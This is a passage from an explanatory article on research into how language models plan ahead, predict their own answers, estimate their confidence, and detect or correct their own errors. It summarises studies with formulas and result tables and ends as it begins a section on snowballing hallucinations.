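Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in short Python programs. They counted a feature as planning for a later token if it directly promoted that token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between the next token and the later one, and removed the later one from the program. Of 60 tasks that the post-trained Gemma 2 2B solved, 13 involved planning by this standard and 11 involved improvisation. The other 36 received neither label.

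In one task the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before it wrote "digits", features for "sort" were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model started a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In one task it failed, features promoted parts of two different formulas, and suppressing the features for the wrong formula led the model to the right one. Post-training may therefore help a model choose among plans that the base model can already form.

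Some of this evidence is weaker than the labels suggest. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers trace a plan to write "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", where the network could hardly have worked out the formula. A feature that promotes "2" for an unrelated reason might affect the program enough to pass the test. Strong suppression can also break the text. In one case the model wrote little but the word "the". Nainani and colleagues left such cases unclassified because the change could have damaged the model's ability to write code at all.

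### How far ahead and how firmly

These experiments show planning over a few words and sometimes over a line of verse or code. In the clearest example, Claude represented a specific word before the line began and used it to shape the words leading up to it. There is fairly strong evidence that the open models prepare a nearby article or verb, but the evidence that they prepare most of a line depends on the test used. None of these studies found a hidden state that controls the wording of a long sentence or paragraph from its start. Ma and Rui's probes failed at eight tokens, which suggests that models don't usually store the exact words of ordinary prose that far in advance, though they may still represent its topic.

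Larger models may plan further. Both conditions in Hanna and Ameisen's definition became easier to detect as the Qwen3 models grew, and forward planning appeared first. But size alone doesn't determine where a model keeps a plan, since Llama 3.1 70B barely used the line break and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B did use it. Researchers have not run these tests on the largest current models, and tracing detailed circuits requires access to the network and a transcoder trained for it.

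A plan of this kind can still change as the model writes. At the line break, Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before either word appeared in the text. After "His hunger was", sampling might produce "a" instead of "like", and "powerful habit" could then become the more likely ending. The hidden state at the line break would still contain "rabbit", but each later pass combines that state with the words drawn since, and those words can outweigh it, as the word "loss" outweighed Zur and colleagues' steering.

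## What a model can say about an answer before writing it

Researchers found the plans for rhymes and articles by looking inside the network, but most users can only ask the model questions. Before it answers, they can ask what it will say or whether its answer will be right. These questions require different knowledge. A model might predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without being able to tell that this is wrong. It might also correctly predict that it will fail at a long multiplication without being able to predict which wrong number it will write.

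### Predicting its own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict how they would respond to a prompt. For example, when asked to complete "Early in 1931, the", a model wrote "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers described the same prompt and asked the model what the second character of its output would be. The correct answer was "i". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

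At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The models might have learned from these examples what they tend to write. To test this, Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself, its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour. Both results suggest that the models used some information about themselves beyond the training examples.

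Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use self-simulation, though they did not test this. The network would compute its answer to the hypothetical prompt internally and then work out the property from that answer. This could explain why even the trained GPT-4o, when asked for the third word of its output, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. To find "Nejd", the network would have to work out "Kingdom" and "of" without each word being fed back in as it normally is. The models also struggled with questions about long outputs, such as stories.

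A more recent benchmark found less favourable results. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of question, including whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. They measured skill by subtracting a baseline score from the model's score. The baseline is a guess based only on how often the model gives each kind of reply, without looking at the particular prompt. A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and the maximum is 1.

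The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Even this is an overestimate, because the researchers set the guesser's score to zero on two of the nine tasks.

In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to predict how a note would affect their answers to a simple sum. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. When the researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds instead of the correct 498, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both had predicted that the note would make no difference because they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights, which would have given the correct total.

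Zeng and colleagues also checked whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, and found no consistent advantage. After training on such questions, a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

The two studies had models predict different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Many of Binder and colleagues' questions concern a few tokens that a network might compute internally, whereas the effect of an edited prompt can depend on a whole line of reasoning. If the network can't simulate that reasoning, it has to rely on general knowledge of how models behave, and a stronger model may have more of that knowledge. Letting the models reason in writing before predicting helped some model families and hurt others.

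### Announcing what is to come

If a reply begins "I will give five reasons in 100 words", that sentence is a forecast, because the model has not yet written the rest of the reply. Its hidden states may already represent some of the reasons, or it may write "five" only because lists of five are common.

One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks measures forecasts of this kind. The researchers give a model a prompt and ask how likely its reply is to have a certain feature. In mathematics, for instance, the feature can be a length of more than 200 words. In one coding example, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its program would use any of a list of built-in functions at 92 per cent. It explained that the usual solution relied on one of them, but only one of its five programs did. The score compares the forecast r with the actual rate g:

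score = 1 − (r − g)²

Here the result is 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 0.77 on this task, only slightly above the lowest score a model could get by always answering 0.5. Such a model could never be off by more than 0.5, so it would score at least 0.75. The average combines many features, so it does not show how well the models forecast length. In Dong and colleagues' earlier experiment on length, most models' own estimates were nearly useless, even though probes could predict the length from the hidden states.

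Zeng and colleagues asked for the forecast in a separate conversation, where it could not affect the reply. If a model instead starts its reply by announcing five reasons in 100 words, the announcement can help make itself true, because it is part of the input to every later pass. If the model numbers its reasons, the text shows after the fourth that one is missing. The word count is harder to meet, because ordinary prose contains no running count and the model processes tokens, not words. The two targets may also conflict. If the first three reasons take 30 words each, only ten words remain for the other two. The model can then miss one of the targets or squeeze the last reasons into a few words, but it can't go back and shorten the first three.

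### Predicting success

Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), distinguished two kinds of confidence. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate from the question alone that it will answer correctly. P(True) is its estimate that a particular answer is correct after reading it. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, calculate P(True) by asking the model whether the answer is right and comparing the probabilities of two possible next tokens:

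P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the next-token distribution gives "True" 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

The difference matters most when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose it solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal P(IK) is 0.6 before every attempt. The ideal P(True) is 1 for each of the six correct answers and 0 for each of the other four.

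A confidence score can be good in two different ways. AUROC measures how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the numbers can be taken at face value. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (size of group / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

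If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90 per cent and 70 of them are right, its ECE is 0.2. Ni and colleagues found that a model can do poorly on ECE but well on AUROC. On five sets of mathematics problems, a trained version of Qwen3-8B had an average P(True) of 0.98, although only 64 per cent of its answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.34, but its AUROC was 0.86, because P(True) was close to 1 for almost all answers but usually slightly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

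### Confidence before and after answering

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared how confident GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were before and after answering. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of solving it. It then answered with written reasoning. Finally, it received the question and its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, without working through the problem again. The tests included 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

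| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

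Most of the gains in AUROC are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, which is about ±0.05 for most of these figures. The clear exception is Claude in mathematics. Its confidence before answering was no better than chance at separating problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but its confidence after answering was fairly informative. In logic, Claude's calibration was clearly worse after it had written an answer.

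*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) reports a larger comparison that used nine datasets and added five open models. The gains were again modest and largest in mathematics. In mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude rose from 0.61 to 0.77, but for the open models it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

According to Kale, longer reasoning brings out information that the question alone does not provide, whereas recalling a fact takes little further computation. This fits the limit on how many dependent steps a network can compute in one forward pass, since it can't determine whether a calculation will go wrong at a step it hasn't reached. Kale used temperature 0, which leaves almost nothing to chance, so the gain in mathematics probably comes from the computation the model did while writing.

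However, logic puzzles also need many steps, and Claude's self-assessment got worse on them, so the length of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Written reasoning can mislead a model as well as inform it, and a model that has just produced a plausible but faulty deduction may judge it correct. Kale's results don't establish whether this happened.

Models' hidden states may also contain more information about whether an answer will be correct than their stated confidence reflects. Kale trained probes on the open models' hidden states to predict correctness. Even before the model answered, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of the stated confidence by 0.11 for factual questions, 0.09 for logic and 0.05 for mathematics. The probes also reduced ECE by 0.18 for factual questions and 0.20 for logic, but by only 0.01 for mathematics. Part of their advantage comes from training on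 answers marked right or wrong, which the models did not have when they stated their confidence. But one would expect a small gain in mathematics if much of the relevant information did not exist until the model began working on the problem.

### One score for every attempt

When a model samples its tokens, the result of an attempt is uncertain even if the model's chance of answering correctly is known exactly. Suppose a model answers question A correctly nine times in ten and question B five times in ten. The best possible forecast is a 0.9 chance of success for every attempt at A and 0.5 for every attempt at B.

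Ten attempts at each of the two questions produce 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, which form 84 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The forecast ranks the correct answer higher in 45 pairs and lower in 5. The other 34 pairs are ties because both answers are to the same question and so have the same forecast. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (45 + 17) / 84 = 0.74. No forecast based only on these questions can achieve a higher AUROC, but a score based on the finished answers could reach 1.

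The variation in success can be split in the same way. If p is the chance of success on a question and p̄ is its average over questions, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

In the example, this is 0.21 = 0.04 + 0.17. A forecast can capture only the 0.04, which comes from differences between the questions. The 0.17 comes from differences between attempts at the same question, which depend on tokens the software has not yet drawn.

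Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from Qwen3-8B's hidden states, and compared its estimates from before and after an answer. Before the answer, the network received only the state at the last token of the prompt, and it learned to predict the share of eight attempts that would be correct. After the answer, it also received information about that particular response. In mathematics, the AUROC was 0.785 before the answer and 0.884 after. On factual questions, which were not part of the network's training, it was 0.650 before and 0.725 after.

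Ni and colleagues say one reason for the gap is that the early score lacks information about the individual response. They caution that their comparison does not isolate this cause, because they trained the two versions on different targets and collected the hidden states differently. The early score was ready in under 50 milliseconds, while the later one took about one to four minutes because the model first had to write its answer. A system could therefore use the early score to decide whether a question needs a search or more computation.

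### Signs of success during reasoning

A model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning between the question and the finished answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning traces into sections that each ended in a possible answer, and trained probes to predict from earlier hidden states whether that answer would be correct.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on competition mathematics was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a section, 69 per cent at the halfway point, 74 per cent shortly before the end and 79 per cent at the end.

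In many of the datasets, most of the possible answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted success could also score well. A reasoning trace often repeats an answer to check it, so in later sections the probe may have been assessing an answer that was already in the text. The probes also transferred poorly between some subjects. A probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.56 on logic problems, compared with 0.67 for one trained on logic. This gap would be surprising if both probes detected the same general signal of correctness.

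A probe can also do well by recognising hard problems, without detecting how the attempt is going. Kirin (2026) examined this problem in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to decide whether a statement in an artificial logic problem was true, false or unknown.

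In an earlier test, Kirin cut each response just before the line labelled as the final answer. But 56 per cent of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Length was also a problem, because long solutions are wrong more often. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of each response, so that every excerpt had the same length, and excluded excerpts in which an automatic check found an answer.

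The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on these excerpts, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used only token probabilities. Kirin then collected responses to 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline facts about each question, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline now scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, but the improvement may have been due to chance. Much of what the probe predicted could therefore also be predicted from the question.

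Comparing two responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin used pairs in which one response ended up correct and the other wrong. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs (95 per cent interval 64 to 83 per cent). The first 48 tokens therefore contained some information about whether that particular response would be correct.

Much of this information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the same excerpts chose the correct response in 75 per cent of the pairs. The probe worked mainly where the wrong response would reach its answer first. In a larger set, it chose correctly in 76 per cent of those pairs and 52 per cent of the rest. It may have detected that the model would answer early, which in this task often led to a mistake. On school mathematics, the probe chose correctly in only 53 per cent of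 pairs, which is consistent with chance. A test on a related model was also inconclusive. The evidence for a signal specific to the attempt therefore comes from one small model and one artificial task.

### What the first token leaves open

Kirin found that the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty, while the first tokens of reasoning predicted more. This pattern plausibly holds in general for problems that take many steps. Before writing, a model may have useful information about how often it succeeds on such questions, but it can't yet have information about a slip that only some attempts will contain. Much less remains open for a short factual answer, because the network may already have retrieved the answer, with only the token left to sample.

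When a model writes a reasoning trace first, more of its answer is settled by the time the visible reply starts. For example, if the model has listed five reasons in the trace and counted their words, it has good grounds for announcing "five reasons in 100 words".

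## How a model judges and corrects an answer after writing it

A model seems to contradict itself if it answers a question under greedy decoding and then judges that answer wrong, because the same weights had just ranked each token of the answer above every alternative.

A model can choose an answer and also say, without contradiction, that it is probably wrong. Suppose the model gives one answer to a quiz question a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each. The first is the best guess, but if these probabilities are accurate, it is wrong seven times in ten. The probabilities don't explain how the model could replace its answer with a better one, since the original already ranked first. To do that, the model has to rank the answers differently once the original is in the text.

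### First-order and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains such reversals with a distinction between first-order and second-order confidence, taken from research on human and animal decisions. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that produced the choice, which in a language model is the probability of the answer's tokens. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished choice, so it can favour a different answer.

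The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no, much as in the measurement of P(True). In a third prompt, they added this verdict and asked the model what it believed the correct answer was. They used greedy decoding throughout, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

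The first answers were right 75.5 per cent of the time and the second answers 79.2 per cent. Gemma was a lenient judge, endorsing 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 questions, it would reject about 78 of its 245 wrong answers and 15 of its 755 right ones. About five in six of its rejections would be correct, and about 18 per cent of the answers it endorsed would be wrong.

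Gemma changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 per cent of those it had endorsed. About a third of the replacements were right. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, because the first prompt forbade reasoning, whereas the second answers were often long and included reasoning. A fairer comparison would let the model answer the question again at the same length without seeing its first attempt.

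### A verdict before the question

Token probabilities predicted whether an answer was right about as well as Gemma's stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. They were much worse at predicting whether Gemma would endorse the answer, as the table shows.

| Predictor of Gemma's verdict | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.53 |
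| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Hidden state at the newline after the answer | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Token probabilities were close to chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject. If Gemma's verdicts only repeated its first-order confidence, token probabilities should have predicted them better. But token probabilities are an imperfect measure of that confidence, because they also depend on how many ways an answer can be worded.

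The last row of the table comes from a linear probe on the hidden state at the line break between the answer and the instruction to check it. Attention runs only backwards, so this state can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction. The network had therefore done most of the evaluation before it processed the instruction. The probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. Its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

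### Whether the network uses the signal

To test whether the state at the newline affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues first removed the information about the answer. They replaced the input vectors of its tokens with averages from other questions, then measured how well Gemma could still separate right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

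Here z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. If a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. On 1,000 questions, the replacement reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored one original hidden state at a time.

| Restored hidden state | Most effective layer tested | Share of the lost d′ recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | about 100% |
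| Newline after the answer | 30 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | about 107% |
| Either of two tokens in the instruction | none | none |

The order of the layers suggests that the evaluation starts at the answer, continues at the newline and reaches the end of the prompt just before the model writes its verdict. A probe could also read the verdict from the two instruction tokens, but restoring their states had no effect, so the model apparently does not use the information there.

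Gemma also doesn't need the newline's state. When the researchers replaced only that state with an average, d′ hardly changed. At layer 27, replacing only the state at the answer's last token gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing both states gave 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold some of the same information.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, blocked attention between positions to trace how a model produces its stated confidence, and found a similar route. The network gathered information from the answer's tokens, stored it at the first position after them, and retrieved it when the model had to state its confidence. The evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

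The stored signal may reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined the same position in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 when the models could later keep their answer or abstain. The hidden states scored 0.49 for that later decision and 0.06 for correctness, on a scale of explained variation from 0 to 1. A model can therefore evaluate its answer internally and still be confident in many errors.

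### Recall and recognition

Kumaran and colleagues compare writing an answer to recall and judging it to recognition. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still know that a suggested name is wrong. Recall has to produce the name from a cue, whereas recognition starts with both the cue and the name.

Suppose a model is asked who composed a certain opera and writes "Verdi". To produce the name, the network had to get from the opera to a composer. Once "Verdi" is in the text, later passes can also use what the network learned about Verdi in training, including which operas he wrote. If this opera is not among them, "Verdi" fits the question badly, even though the question led the model to write it.

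A model that detects a wrong answer cannot necessarily correct it. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the old one. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The probe at the newline did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.61.

The probe reached 0.81 to 0.86 when GPT-4o supplied the wrong answers, but that test was easier because it included many questions that Gemma had answered correctly at first. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer at all. So the evidence that the state at the newline affects the verdict is stronger than the evidence that it contains information about how to repair the model's own errors.

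### When a second look does harm

Earlier models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, criticised the answer, and answered again without outside help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of review.

| Model | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
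|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

The outcome depends on how many errors the model repairs and how many right answers it spoils:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of these repaired) − (share right × share of these spoiled)

GPT-4 got only 4.5 per cent of the mathematics problems wrong at first. Correcting a third of those would have added 1.5 percentage points, but changing 1.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. Gemma avoided this danger in the trivia experiment because it was a lenient judge and accepted almost all of its right answers.

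Huang and colleagues think that asking a model to review its answer can itself push the model towards changing it. On the multiple-choice common-sense test, GPT-3.5 frequently switched from a right answer to a wrong one because the wrong options often looked relevant.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose to 84.3 per cent in mathematics and 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions. Under this procedure the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test even random guesses among the remaining options would raise the score. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the model can detect its own errors.

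A model told that its answer is wrong still has to find the mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models made better use of this information when they had written their reasoning as separate, complete thoughts instead of continuous text.

### Correcting a reply while writing it

A model can also correct itself within a reply, without a new prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how 14 open models without reasoning traces handled the same error when it was in the user's message and when Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the paper's simplest example, a model's reply to "1 + 1" began with "The answer is 3", and the model ended the reply there. When the same words were in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2.

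Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative loss of accuracy when the error is in the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with error in reply / accuracy with error in user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 20 per cent of the time when the error is in its own output, and 80 per cent when it is in the user's message, has a blind spot of 0.75. The average was 0.645. The models could correct many of the same errors in the user's message, so those failures did not come from missing knowledge. However, the two cases differ in more than apparent authorship, because an error in the user's message also lets the model start a fresh reply.

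Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. With "Wait" added, Qwen3-14B went from 12 to 87 per cent correct with its reasoning trace switched off, about the same as with the trace on. A reply is unlikely to end right after "Wait", and in training text a correction often follows the word. Tsui found that the median example in several datasets for training ordinary assistants contained no words of this kind, while the median examples in two large sets of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

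A word like "Wait" can start a review without identifying an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested a more direct sign of doubt, the model's stated confidence. Four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were that the solution was still on track. At their first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of at most 0.56. The format may contribute to this, because a model that has written "95%" after several steps is likely to repeat it.

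Theron then wrote in the confidence ratings himself. After the first wrong step, models given a rating of 10 per cent recovered more often than those given 95 per cent, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. After a correct step, the low rating reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models responded to doubt whether or not it was justified, so the ability they lacked was telling which steps to doubt.

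Some models recover from errors without such help. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model then finished the solution. The table gives the share of correct answers in school mathematics.

| Model | Normal solution | After an error in its own opening |
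|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

In one problem, the question set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and restarted the calculation. Errors like this are relatively easy to catch because they contradict the question, which the model can still read. QwQ's score fell to 24 per cent when the opening came from another model. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking its work depends on a familiar writing style.

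### Noticing, saying and repairing

Self-correction involves noticing an error, reporting it and repairing it, which do not always occur together. A model notices an error if its hidden states distinguish the error from a correct answer in a way that can affect later text. It reports the error if it writes that something is wrong, and repairs it if it ends with the right answer. Gemma often said that an answer was wrong and then replaced it with another wrong one. It also changed about a quarter of the wrong answers it had endorsed. The hidden state at the newline predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, which of these endorsed answers it would change, so the state reflected doubt that was missing from the verdict.

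Reasoning models sometimes repair an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning traces. One trace reached the wrong answer of $20 as a result, but the reply gave the correct $18 with no explicit correction. Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gave a correct reply after a wrong trace in 55 to 78 per cent of school mathematics problems. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B made open corrections much more often, in 43 per cent of these problems and 82 per cent of a harder set.

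A model might produce such a reply by solving the problem again, without detecting the mistake. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question in one experiment and made the reply start with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The pattern persisted in both, although a model could still recalculate from numbers in the trace. They also steered the models with the average difference between silently repaired replies and ordinary ones. This made the models better at identifying mistakes in other tasks, which suggests the silent repairs involve some detection.

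Judging whether a repair was silent can be difficult. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in solutions that a model had got right and sorted the continuations into three groups. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases in school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general exam questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The other continuations either corrected the error openly or continued as if it were not there. The share of wrong answers is much more reliable than the share labelled silent, which ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on the instructions given to the model that sorted the continuations.

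In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma 2 9B recovered from almost every error in school mathematics, while the larger Gemma 2 27B rarely recovered in Silver and colleagues' experiment. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved and changed a number or an operation in one step. Silver and colleagues also changed key phrases, which can redirect the whole solution. A recovery rate therefore depends on the kind of error as much as on the model.

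### Planted errors and natural ones

Errors that researchers insert may also be easier to catch than a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach small models to correct themselves in multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They inserted wrong steps into correct solutions, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They trained the models to write the admission and the right step, but not the wrong step. Accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

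The researchers then compared the planted errors with natural ones from versions of the same models that they had trained only on correct solutions. The table also includes figures from two other experiments.

| Model and outcome | Planted error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B announces a mistake in Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B announces a mistake in multiplication | 83% | 20% |
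| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B corrects a mistake in multiplication | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B rejects a wrong trivia answer | 69–98% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 models reply correctly after a wrong trace | over 55% | 7–11% |

The trivia figures come from a test of 1,929 questions in which Kumaran and colleagues described every answer as "the candidate's answer", so the prompt did not identify which answers were the model's own. The model rejected 69 per cent of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o and 98 per cent of unrelated ones. Phan and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of all ordinary replies combined a wrong trace with a right answer, but most traces were correct. Among wrong traces on school mathematics, the share with a right answer was 7 to 11 per cent, as the table shows. Tsui found a similar pattern when he showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, where they caught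 only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

Part of the difference arises because models make natural errors mostly on questions that are hard for them, whereas researchers can insert an error into the solution to an easy one. But Wu and colleagues' planted errors closely resembled the natural ones. With 10,000 attempts at each step, their program reproduced at least 95 per cent of the natural multiplication errors exactly.

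The errors differed in where they occurred. Suppose a solution says that 9,872 + 86,380 is 106,252, when the correct sum is 96,252. If the network would normally get this sum right, the written number conflicts with its calculation. If it got the sum wrong because it handles the carried digit badly, repeating the calculation will produce the same number. Qwen2.5-Math detected 78 per cent of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40 per cent. When a model's output flagged a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

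### A second judgement from the same weights

A model can judge an answer after writing it because the answer is now part of the input, so the network can do a different computation. To write "Canberra", it has to find a city that fits the question, but once the name is written, it can check whether that city fits. For some tasks, checking is much easier than finding. To check a Sudoku move, a model only has to compare the number with the others in its row, column and box, while finding the move may take a search. If the model also writes out its check, it can do more steps that build on one another than one forward pass allows.

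A model checks its answer with the same weights that produced it. If training has firmly linked "capital of Australia" to Sydney, the model is likely to write "Sydney" and then judge it correct. A second review will probably give the same result. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they had copies of one model debate their answers to school mathematics problems. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0 per cent accuracy, while a simple majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2 per cent.

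A model has a better chance of catching an error that comes from sampling than one its weights support. If the network gives Canberra a probability of 0.67 and Sydney 0.24, the software will still sometimes draw "Sydney". The weights make the right answer more probable, so the model can recognise the mistake on a later pass, and "Canberra" is a likely replacement. Greedy decoding avoids such draws, so more of the remaining errors are ones the weights support. To catch those, a model needs a check that relies on different knowledge, such as multiplying out a factorisation, or outside evidence, such as a search result or a program's output.

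## How one early word leads to a false answer

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number. It then explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, the same model correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls the factorisation a snowballed hallucination. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. A hallucination is snowballed if it supports an earlier false statement and the model rejects it when asked about it alone.

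### Defending a wrong first word

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with greedy decoding on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no.
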